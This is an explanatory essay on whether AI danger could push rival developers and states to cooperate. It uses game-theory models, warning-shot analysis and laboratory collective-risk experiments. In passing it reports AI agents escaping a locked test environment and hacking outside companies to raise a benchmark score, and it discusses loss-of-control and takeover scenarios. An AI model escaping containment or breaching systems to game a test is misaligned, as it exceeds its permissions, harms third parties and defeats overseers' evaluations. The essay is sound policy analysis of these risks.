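# Could advanced AI force humanity to cooperate? The case for and against relying on a crisis

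## What it would mean for AI to force cooperation

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. Several of their leaders think the technology could cause a catastrophe if it advances too fast. They keep advancing it because their rivals do, and years of open letters and summits have done little to change that. Some people now put their hope in the danger itself, expecting that AI will eventually create a threat so obvious that rival companies and states have to cooperate, even if no one has persuaded them to. On this view, AI is a forcing function, meaning a condition or event that leaves people no acceptable option except to change their behaviour.

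Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came close to expressing this hope in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He described the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" that will test humanity. He ended by saying that people in the darkest circumstances tend to find, "seemingly at the last minute, the strength and wisdom needed to prevail." A reply on the forum LessWrong, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, compared this strategy to Inspector Clouseau's.

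But people can fail a test, and Amodei did not claim that AI would make anyone cooperate. In the same essay he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", since authoritarian states would carry on if companies in democracies held back. By September he had changed his mind about the pace, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He changed his mind because of the danger he saw, but it is harder for a group of rivals to do so at the same time.

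### Why nobody slows down alone

In a collective-action problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each person gains by not holding back. At a seated concert, for example, anyone who stands up gets a better view. The people behind then have to stand to see, and soon the whole audience is standing, less comfortable and with the same view as before. Everyone would prefer that all sat, but nobody gains by sitting down alone.

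Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, drawing on decades of work in game theory, breaks the problem into five conditions:

- There are several independent actors.
- Each chooses between two actions, one of which harms the others.
- The harmful action pays each actor more, whatever the rest do.
- All of them would do better if everyone held back than if nobody did.
- Nobody can easily enforce restraint.

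The two payoff conditions are enough to produce the bad outcome when the actors choose only once. Weak enforcement helps explain why it persists. In the concert example, an usher could quickly solve the problem. Dasdan also cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can escape such traps when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, members can monitor one another and penalties increase gradually. Frontier AI has a small group of actors but mostly lacks the monitoring and penalties.

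Suppose two AI developers would each slow down if the other did. If one slows alone, it loses customers and researchers to the other, and the danger hardly shrinks, because the other builds much the same system a few months later. Both developers reason this way, so they race even though both would sign an agreement to slow down together.

In July 2026, staff at the leading companies described their own position in nearly these terms. More than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration (full text reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

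Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the usual name for the race between AI developers, but the name may be wrong. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Two developers who really would slow down once the other had slowed are in an assurance game, and what they lack is trust. People outside the companies can't easily tell which game they are in, because a company can promise to slow down if everyone else does without meaning it. In an assurance game, a crisis would have to convince each side that the other will hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would have to change the incentive to race.

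### Three versions of the claim

People who say that AI will force cooperation can mean different things. Some mean that the technology itself changes what is in each rival's interest. If a system too powerful to control would ruin even the rival that won the race to build it, then holding back is no longer a sacrifice. This incentive version doesn't require anything to go wrong, as long as people can see where the technology is heading. Good evidence for it would be rivals holding back without an accident to prompt them, and continuing to hold back even when one of them could pull ahead by not doing so.

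Anthropic provided a partial example in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident lay behind the decision. The delay shows restraint without an accident, but it is weak evidence for the incentive version, which requires slowing down to be in a company's own interest. Amodei presented the delay as a substantial sacrifice in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

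In the accident version, which is more popular, rivals keep racing until something goes badly wrong, or nearly does, and the shock pushes them to negotiate. The policy institute Chatham House says that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only when the consequences of inaction grow too severe. Its examples of possible shocks include cascading AI failures that freeze financial markets and autonomous weapons that cross a "red line". A shock can work even if leaders become no wiser, because a crisis leaves them less time to decide, weakens the people who would normally block a decision, and makes coordination look like the solution.

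The accident version is distinct from the incentive version because an accident may frighten developers without changing their incentives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to human-level AI, illustrates this. In the model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following, however large the developer believes it to be after an accident. The accident would then change the race only if it were bad enough to make governments alter the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause. The result rests on strong assumptions, including that second place is worth almost nothing.

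To count as evidence for the accident version, cooperation would have to follow the accident, include companies or states that the accident did not touch, and go beyond what was already under way. The last condition is hard to check. On 21 July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. The breach may not explain the statement, because Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, and drafting had presumably begun before the disclosure. Amodei's change of mind is just as hard to assign to one version. In September he cited both the OpenAI breach and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The second reason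 is about the technology and would belong to the incentive version.

In the last version, AI might make cooperation easier by giving people tools to bargain and to check on one another. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI systems that could process the mass of material in a negotiation among many parties, and a secure go-between that could examine secrets neither side would show the other. A rival could then learn that a promise had been kept without learning anything else. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* invites proposals for such tools, including ones that search for agreements that would benefit every side.

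The tools version would gain support if parties refused a deal because they had no way to verify compliance, then accepted it once an AI system provided one. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* calls the field "not a mature area". The tools could also serve bad ends, since a price-fixing cartel needs monitoring and trusted go-betweens as much as a treaty does. "Force" is the wrong word here, because making cooperation easier leaves everyone free to refuse it.

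### What counts as a warning shot

Discussions of the accident version usually focus on warning shots, which are events short of irreversible catastrophe that make a larger future danger evident to the people who could act on it. Even an AI failure that killed hundreds of people would not be a warning shot if everybody blamed it on a single careless company. A near miss, meaning an event that almost caused great harm, can be one, but only if the right people hear of it and recognize the larger danger.

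Whether an incident serves as a warning shot depends on who is judging it. The OpenAI breach did little damage, yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Amodei granted that the incident was easy to dismiss because no one was hurt, but argued that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, no worse behaved but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. Both men treated the breach as a warning shot, while someone who saw it as an ordinary security lapse would not. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question which warning shots would matter to which decision makers.

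Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that early warning shots are better than late ones, other things equal, because people can control them more easily and have more time to work out what they mean.

### Expecting a crisis and relying on one

Suppose villagers are sure that their council will pay for a traffic light at a dangerous crossing only after someone dies there. They could take any of five attitudes to that death.

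- Someone who expects it predicts the death, and the traffic light after it.
- Someone who prepares for it draws up plans and prices, so that the council can approve the light the next morning.
- Someone who waits for it drops the campaign until then.
- Someone who allows it notices that a hedge has grown over the stop sign, and leaves the hedge alone.
- Someone who causes it takes the stop sign down.

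All five can hold the same forecast. They differ in everything else they would need to believe, and more evidence for the forecast does not establish those other beliefs.

Preparing for a crisis requires the least confidence that one will come. It makes sense even for people who doubt it, provided the preparation takes few resources. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, gave this kind of reason for signing "Pacing the Frontier". In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, Ball said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. AI companies still have much to prepare. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that they have set internal thresholds for tightening their own safeguards but have no shared triggers or protocols for a crisis that involves several of them. Their most important discussions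 with each other might not begin until the emergency is under way.

The case for waiting needs much more, as an example with invented numbers shows. Say there is an 80% chance of a crisis that humanity survives, and a 50% chance that such a crisis produces a good agreement. Waiting then succeeds 40% of the time. Now say that an effort to get agreement today has only a 10% chance of working, and does not change the later odds if it fails. Trying now and falling back on the crisis succeeds 46% of the time (10% plus 40% of the remaining 90%). Raising the 80% would raise both totals, but trying now would stay ahead. In this example, waiting is the better choice only if a failed early attempt cuts the later chance of success from 40% to below about 33%.

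It might do such damage. In January Amodei blamed a backlash against AI safety on people who had demanded extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. He wanted limited rules at once, and stronger ones if stronger evidence of danger appeared. That is a serious argument for holding some demands back, but he proposed waiting for evidence, which a laboratory test can provide without anyone getting hurt. Chatham House expects a crisis to create the political will to act, but still warns against waiting for one unprepared, because the resulting rules may be badly designed.

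Allowing a crisis is a different kind of act, because someone who could prevent a particular accident decides not to. This might be an engineer who has found a flaw or an official who could order a test. A forecast of how governments will react cannot show that this person may let others come to harm, because that is a moral question. Someone who causes a crisis is also responsible for the harm itself and has to find a way to keep it small. Demonstrations come close to causing a crisis without doing so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the question of how researchers could set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots. These would cause alarm on purpose but do no damage if the controls held.

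### Four tests of success

After a shock, somebody nearly always announces a measure. It must pass four tests to count as the kind of cooperation people hope for, and it can pass one while failing the other three.

One test of cooperation is whether the main rivals take part. "Pacing the Frontier" drew signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent. The most important rival states are the United States and China, and people disagree about how far an effort without China could get. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would catch up before a slowdown confined to the United States had lasted long enough. Someone who thinks a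 year or two would be enough could settle for less participation.

A commitment is binding if it creates legal obligations, which a declaration or a voluntary pledge does not. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to staff in September 2026 about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in November, proposing that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Even if every lab joined the voluntary pause, any of them could leave at any time.

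Cooperation would have to address the danger, but a frightened government may regulate whatever is easiest to regulate. Carlsmith points out that warning shots may bring attention to the problem of controlling AI without bringing a solution, if the problem is hard enough. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline would connect the two main rivals, but they would use it to report accidents that had already begun, and it would not slow the work that might lead to one.

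Restraint also has to last after the fear that produced it fades, and to hold when one side first sees a chance to pull ahead. Anthropic's voluntary, unilateral delay was due to run from November to January.

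## Why a shared danger might make rivals cooperate

Whether restraint lasts depends partly on what each side could gain by abandoning it. A shared danger can reduce that gain or turn it into a loss. A simple game with invented numbers shows how large the danger has to be, and why fear alone may not be enough.

### Adding a catastrophe to the race

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other holds back, 1 rather than 0 if the other races), yet both would prefer 3 each to 1 each.

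Now suppose racing can cause a catastrophe in which each side loses L, no matter who caused it. The probability of catastrophe is p if one side races, q if both do, and zero if neither does. On average, a side that races alone now gets 5 − pL and its rival gets −pL. If both race, each gets 1 − qL.

A side that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 by holding back too and 5 − pL by racing. Holding back is better if pL > 2, meaning that the expected damage from racing alone is greater than the 2 points it would gain. A side that expects its rival to race gets −pL by holding back and 1 − qL by racing, so it should hold back only if (q − p)L > 1. The choice then depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If the rival has already created nearly all of the danger, holding back alone prevents almost nothing, even if the catastrophe would be terrible.

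With L = 10, small changes in the probabilities produce different games:

| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | One races | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, q = 0.15 | 3 each | racer 4, other −1 | −0.5 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.35 | 3 each | racer 2, other −3 | −2.5 each | Assurance game |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.5 | 3 each | racer 2, other −3 | −4 each | Holding back is always best |

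In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides now lose by racing, but they race anyway. In the assurance game, a side that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race, because racing would cut its payoff from 3 to 2. But a side that expects its rival to race will race too, because it would lose 2.5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Because of the danger, each side now wants to keep a promise to hold back as long as the other keeps it. But neither can tell from the danger alone what the other will do, so the outcome depends on trust and verification. With p at 0.3, q must be above 0.4 for holding back to be the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the last row. Game theorists call this a harmony game, where cooperation needs no treaty.

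The more rivals fear a shared danger, the less they may need to trust each other in order to cooperate. In the assurance game above, holding back is the better bet if a side thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one-third. If L were 8 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than 60%.

Fear can also restrain just one side. With p = 0.15, q = 0.3 and L = 10, each side prefers to race only if the other holds back. This is the game of chicken, in which the more frightened player gives way and the other wins the prize.

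### Does a second racer add to the danger?

The gap between p and q depends on what kind of danger AI poses. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyzes a similar game in which two players decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. If each process carries a separate risk, two are twice as dangerous as one. Raising the risk then turns the game from a prisoner's dilemma directly into one in which starting the process hurts even the player who starts it. If instead such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which, a second process adds no danger. A player who expects the other to start may then as well start too, however high the risk. When the risk is high enough, this is an assurance game. Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere between these two.

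Conitzer compares the assurance game to two tenants of a duplex whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. Either tenant would give up candles if living there alone. But a tenant whose neighbour lights candles gains nothing by going without, since one candle is enough to burn down the house. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in this position, and suggests that the best explanation is habit. Both tenants used to burn tiny candles safely, and now that the shops sell only huge ones, each still expects the other to light them. If habit keeps AI developers racing, a crisis could help without changing any payoffs, by making each side revise what it expects of the other.

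More elaborate models also leave a wide range of cases in which cooperation depends on trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of losing control of what it has built. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, then by the paper's formulas a mutual pause becomes stable once the catastrophe of losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if the catastrophe were about 8.9 times as bad. Between those two figures, the states are in an assurance game. If one state is far ahead, it may pause for fear of catastrophe while the other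 races to overtake it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two companies that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes more likely the further AI gets ahead of it. Of the two strategies they compare, only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. Restraint is easier to sustain if safety research moves faster or the companies care more about future profits. But even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, at some levels of risk two companies that expect each other to race will do so.

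Several models give the same result, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all of them have two rational players who agree about how dangerous the technology is.

### The danger each side believes in

Real rivals may disagree about the probabilities, and one sceptic is enough to restart the race, even if the sceptic is wrong. Suppose the true probabilities are those of the assurance game (p = 0.3, q = 0.35). One side believes them, but its rival thinks they are 0.1 and 0.15. The rival will race whatever the other side does, and the worried side, knowing this, does better by racing too.

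In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude that countries will keep accelerating AGI development until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In their model, cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides exceed the advantage of being first, although the countries may still race. But the countries share the same perceptions from the start, so the model can't show how rivals would come to share them.

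When an accident happens in public, everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it too. This is probably the best argument game theory offers for the claim that an accident could make rivals cooperate. A classified briefing can convince one government, but its rival won't know that it did. A breach would not create this shared knowledge if a company kept it quiet or if each country explained it differently.

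The chance of catastrophe needed to change rivals' incentives depends on how bad they think catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a rule for a race in which only the winner's AI matters. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. Both have also spoken in favour of pacing AI development, but their companies are still competing. This would fit either an assurance game without trust or a prisoner's dilemma.

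The nine-to-one ratio is a guess, and it may be too high for individual decision-makers. A commenter on the post pointed out that, for someone alive today, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks that way puts a much higher value on winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. But founding an institute requires little sacrifice, so a state giving up something valuable because of the danger would be better evidence.

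### When the reasons to race are reasons to stop

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that rival states know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing a terrible idea. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr similarly hoped that the danger of the atomic bomb would give rival powers a reason to cooperate.

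If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack a rival's project to build it before the project was finished. The state racing to build it could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but one that large would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

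Winning an AI race would also be dangerous. To defeat every other military, an AI system would probably have to improve very suddenly, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge could use it to overpower their own government. If the US raced China to protect democracy, winning might therefore end democracy in the US.

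For these reasons Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it is more than about 11% sure that the other will. Even verification that is far from perfect could therefore be enough. They expect states could spot the huge data centres involved without inspecting each other's laboratories, but concede this would become harder if developers learned to build superintelligence with less computing power.

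They also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if the United States believed that the chance of China building superintelligence had fallen below 10%.

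The Manhattan Trap argument works best against people who already believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, with no sudden winner, has less reason to race to superintelligence or to fear the race. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its civilian and military uses are too hard to separate. They hope instead for a treaty limited to superintelligence.

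Eric Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, considers what a state should do if it wants to cooperate and its rival doesn't. Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, assigns payoffs to two great powers that can seek either defensive security or domination:

| | Rival seeks security | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| State seeks security | +95 each | state −100, rival +100 |
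| State seeks domination | state +100, rival −100 | "±100?" for both |

Mutual security is worth almost as much as victory because advanced AI could make both sides enormously rich. According to Drexler, leaders don't choose it because they don't think it is possible. Since nobody will accept defeat either, a contest for domination looks to them like the only realistic option.

Drexler lists three obstacles to getting out of the race. Leaders may not know that mutual security is feasible, armies and ministries are organised around winning, and each side fears that the other would exploit any concession. Coercive cooperation means pressing a rival to overcome these obstacles for its own good. Much of the pressure would come from the growing dangers of the race, and the rest from ordinary diplomacy.

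Drexler borrows a distinction between threats and warnings from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish the other side, which may not believe it if the punishment would also hurt the punisher. A warning is a description of what will happen anyway. For example, a state's promise to launch a nuclear strike in defence of an ally is a threat that people may doubt, while its statement that it will defend its own territory is a warning that nobody doubts. Telling a rival that an unlimited arms race could destroy both countries is also a warning, so Drexler expects it to be more believable and less provocative than a threat. But the rival still has to accept the forecast. Drexler hopes that open analysis, done with the help of AI, will persuade it, though if that fails, an accident might.

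By Drexler's numbers, a state would still gain 5 points by seeking domination while its rival sought security. If the contest for domination is worth zero on average, this is a prisoner's dilemma with a very small temptation to cheat. Monitoring could remove that temptation if it had more than a 5% chance of exposing a cheat and restarting the contest. But Drexler admits that the numbers cover only material welfare and may leave out the joy of crushing an enemy. They also depend on the assumption that AI can make defence stronger than attack. Drexler treats it as a truism that advanced AI, properly positioned, "can thwart anything", but a state may be unwilling to give up offensive weapons on that assumption.

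### Why rivals might race anyway

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that rivals can be less safe when they know more about each other. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

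If two teams would hate losing as much as they would hate a disaster, and skill can vary twice as widely as precautions, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero when neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own skill, and 42% when both teams know everything. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. When teams mind losing less, they can be safer knowing everything than knowing only their own skill, but they are never safer than when they know nothing.

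This counts against the hope that inspections or AI tools will build trust by letting rivals look inside each other's laboratories. However, the teams in this model choose their precautions once and can't make agreements. When companies can react to each other, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. The longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Both findings can be true if different kinds of information have different effects. Inspectors would ideally report whether a rival has really slowed down, which helps, without revealing how close the race is, which may do harm.

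Rivals may also race because they expect to win. In the worked game, racing against a racing rival is worth 1 to each side before counting the catastrophe. A leader who feels certain of victory might value it at 5. In the assurance game, that leader should hold back only if more than 82% sure that the rival will do the same, up from 33%. Both leaders can be this confident at once, although at least one must be wrong.

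Leaders who think they are more careful than their rivals have another reason to race, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls a "saviour premium". It equals the harm a catastrophe would do multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of building safe AI, as the leader sees them. If a leader thinks their own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and their rival's has a 70% chance, the premium is a fifth of that harm. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more this leader wants to build AI first. The paper finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An accident at one company could then make the others race harder, if they took it as proof that the company was careless.

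The paper is also more pessimistic than most because it starts with the race already under way. A player can deploy a dangerous system or let its rival deploy one, but cannot ensure that neither does. In the RAND model, the countries choose before the race has begun, and fear of a catastrophe can hold them back. This difference explains much of the disagreement about whether danger deters. A greater danger makes agreement more attractive if the rivals can still agree that nobody will build the system, but if each believes that somebody is bound to build it, they treat the danger as unavoidable.

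Experimenters have studied whether real people reason like the players in these models, using groups whose members could all lose money together.

### The political case for a crisis

Game theorists usually treat a state as if it were one person, but companies, ministries, legislators and voters can all block an agreement that would be good for their country. The political case for a crisis is that it can overcome this resistance even if the states' own incentives stay the same.

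In *From crisis to opportunity*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in 2022 that the world needs a "goldilocks" crisis, one big enough to make leaders, companies, scientists and activists work towards common goals but not so crippling that they can't. He thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine qualified. It gave NATO a new sense of purpose, drew Sweden and Finland towards membership and persuaded Germany to spend far more on defence. In a video from the same period, he said that Covid had been "too divided and too small" to force global cooperation, and that he was not confident disruptive technologies, including AI, would be the right kind of crisis.

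Bremmer's argument depends on a crisis of the right size, which may never come. He also assumes that people will agree about what has happened and who is to blame. Western governments agreed about Ukraine, but they were allies uniting against a rival, and an AI agreement would have to unite the rivals themselves. If Americans blamed China for an AI disaster, or China blamed the United States, each country might unite against the other and speed up its AI development. Covid is a closer parallel because it threatened both countries, and by Bremmer's account it left them further apart.

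Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) begins by explaining why binding agreement looks nearly impossible today. The United States and China both see AI as a source of global dominance, smaller powers are counting on it for economic growth, and military rivals can't trust each other's promises. Better summits won't change any of that, but according to Chatham House a crisis might, because governments act faster and vetoes are weaker while it lasts. It cites as precedents the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to new rules for risks that experts had understood for years.

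In a crisis, governments may act faster and with fewer checks on them, but they won't necessarily choose to cooperate. They could just as quickly take over their national AI companies and order them to go faster. A crisis may also stop a minister or an industry lobby from blocking an agreement, but China and the United States could each still refuse the other's proposals.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman makes the boldest version of this argument in his review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), writing that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The modern taboo against chemical weapons owes much to their use in the First World War. Chesterman acknowledges that governments can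 sometimes act swiftly, as they did to protect the ozone layer, but notes that decades of climate change have produced much less action.

Chesterman starts from changes that happened and traces them back to a crisis. An earlier disaster is easy to find for each one, but this method leaves out the disasters that led to no change. Chesterman also assumes that what was true of wars between states will be true of a technology that a few companies control. Even if Chesterman is right that change requires a crisis, a crisis won't necessarily bring change.

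Chesterman is doubtful about AI, which he describes as a fast-moving problem with no consensus and little willingness to coordinate. He complains that a leading book on AI governance uses the word "we" more than 400 times without explaining why the states and companies with the power to act would want to. Even if a disaster frightened all of them, they might still want different things.

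## Laboratory experiments on groups that face a shared loss

In the models, rivals who fear the same catastrophe can still fail to prevent it if each doubts that the others will hold back. Economists and psychologists have studied this problem with volunteers who could lose real money. Each player must give something up, or the whole group risks losing far more. Most of these researchers had climate change in mind, but the choice resembles the one AI developers face.

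### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard version of this experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six students, who don't know one another's identities, each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then sees what the others paid. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose all of it with a probability they were told at the start.

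A fair share is €20 each, or €2 per round. Milinski's team tried three levels of risk, with ten groups at each:

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Each player's payoff if all pay a fair share | Average payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, the players had good reason to keep their money and take the chance. At 50%, keeping the money and paying were worth the same on average. Only the groups facing a 90% risk would clearly do better by cooperating, and half of them still failed. Vicens and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, also stress that most groups missed the target.

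The players who faced a 90% risk of loss were in something like an assurance game. Someone who expects the others to fall short does better to stop paying, because a fund that misses the target, even at €118, protects nobody. A larger danger did produce more cooperation, as the incentive version of the claim predicts. But only about half of these groups reached the target, even though each had just six members, who knew exactly how much they needed to raise and could see each other's payments.

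### Promises and unequal players

Milinski's players all started with the same amount and could not talk. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues changed both conditions in a game with a 50% risk and 240 students. A computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it took €2 per round from each player. In the unequal groups, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, so when players could start choosing, the "poor" had €28 left and the "rich" still had €40. Some groups could also announce, twice during the game, how much they planned to pay, but these pledges were not binding.

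Without pledges, five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal groups did. With pledges, seven equal groups and six unequal groups reached it. With so few groups, the rise from two to six could be due to chance.

The poor players had a reason to withhold money. If everyone paid €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would finish with €26 and a poor one with €14, which is also what a poor player could expect from paying nothing and risking the loss. In the groups that succeeded, the rich players narrowed this gap by paying more. They paid an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players agreed that the rich should pay more, but only 62% of the rich did.

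A freeze on AI development would raise the same difficulty, because it would preserve the leader's advantage. A country that is behind would gain less from a freeze, so the leader might have to offer it something early on. Poorer players don't always hold out, however. Vicens and colleagues found that they gave up a larger share of their money than richer players did, sometimes twice as large.

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. The messages helped cooperative players keep going after the group had fallen behind, but had no effect on determined free riders.

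### When nobody knows where the danger begins

All these players knew that €120 would be enough, but nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that players almost always avoided a catastrophe when they knew the threshold that would trigger it, even if they were unsure how much they would lose. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed.

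Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty about the threshold for a shared loss it takes to stop groups from cooperating. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it lay in a range around 150, with every value equally likely.

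| Threshold, in chips | Average loss a player avoids by buying one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the chip that reaches 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
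| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10, though one cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

The second column explains the collapse. A €1 chip returns €0.05 to its buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, buying one more chip within that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. This saves the buyer €1.50 on average, which is more than the chip costs. If the range is 20 chips wide, the average saving falls to €0.75 and the buyer loses money. Buying a chip stops being worthwhile once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips.

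The group would still gain from every chip. Even with a threshold between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range costs €1, saves the ten players €1.50 between them and pays them another €0.50. But the player who pays the €1 gets back only a tenth of the benefit, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

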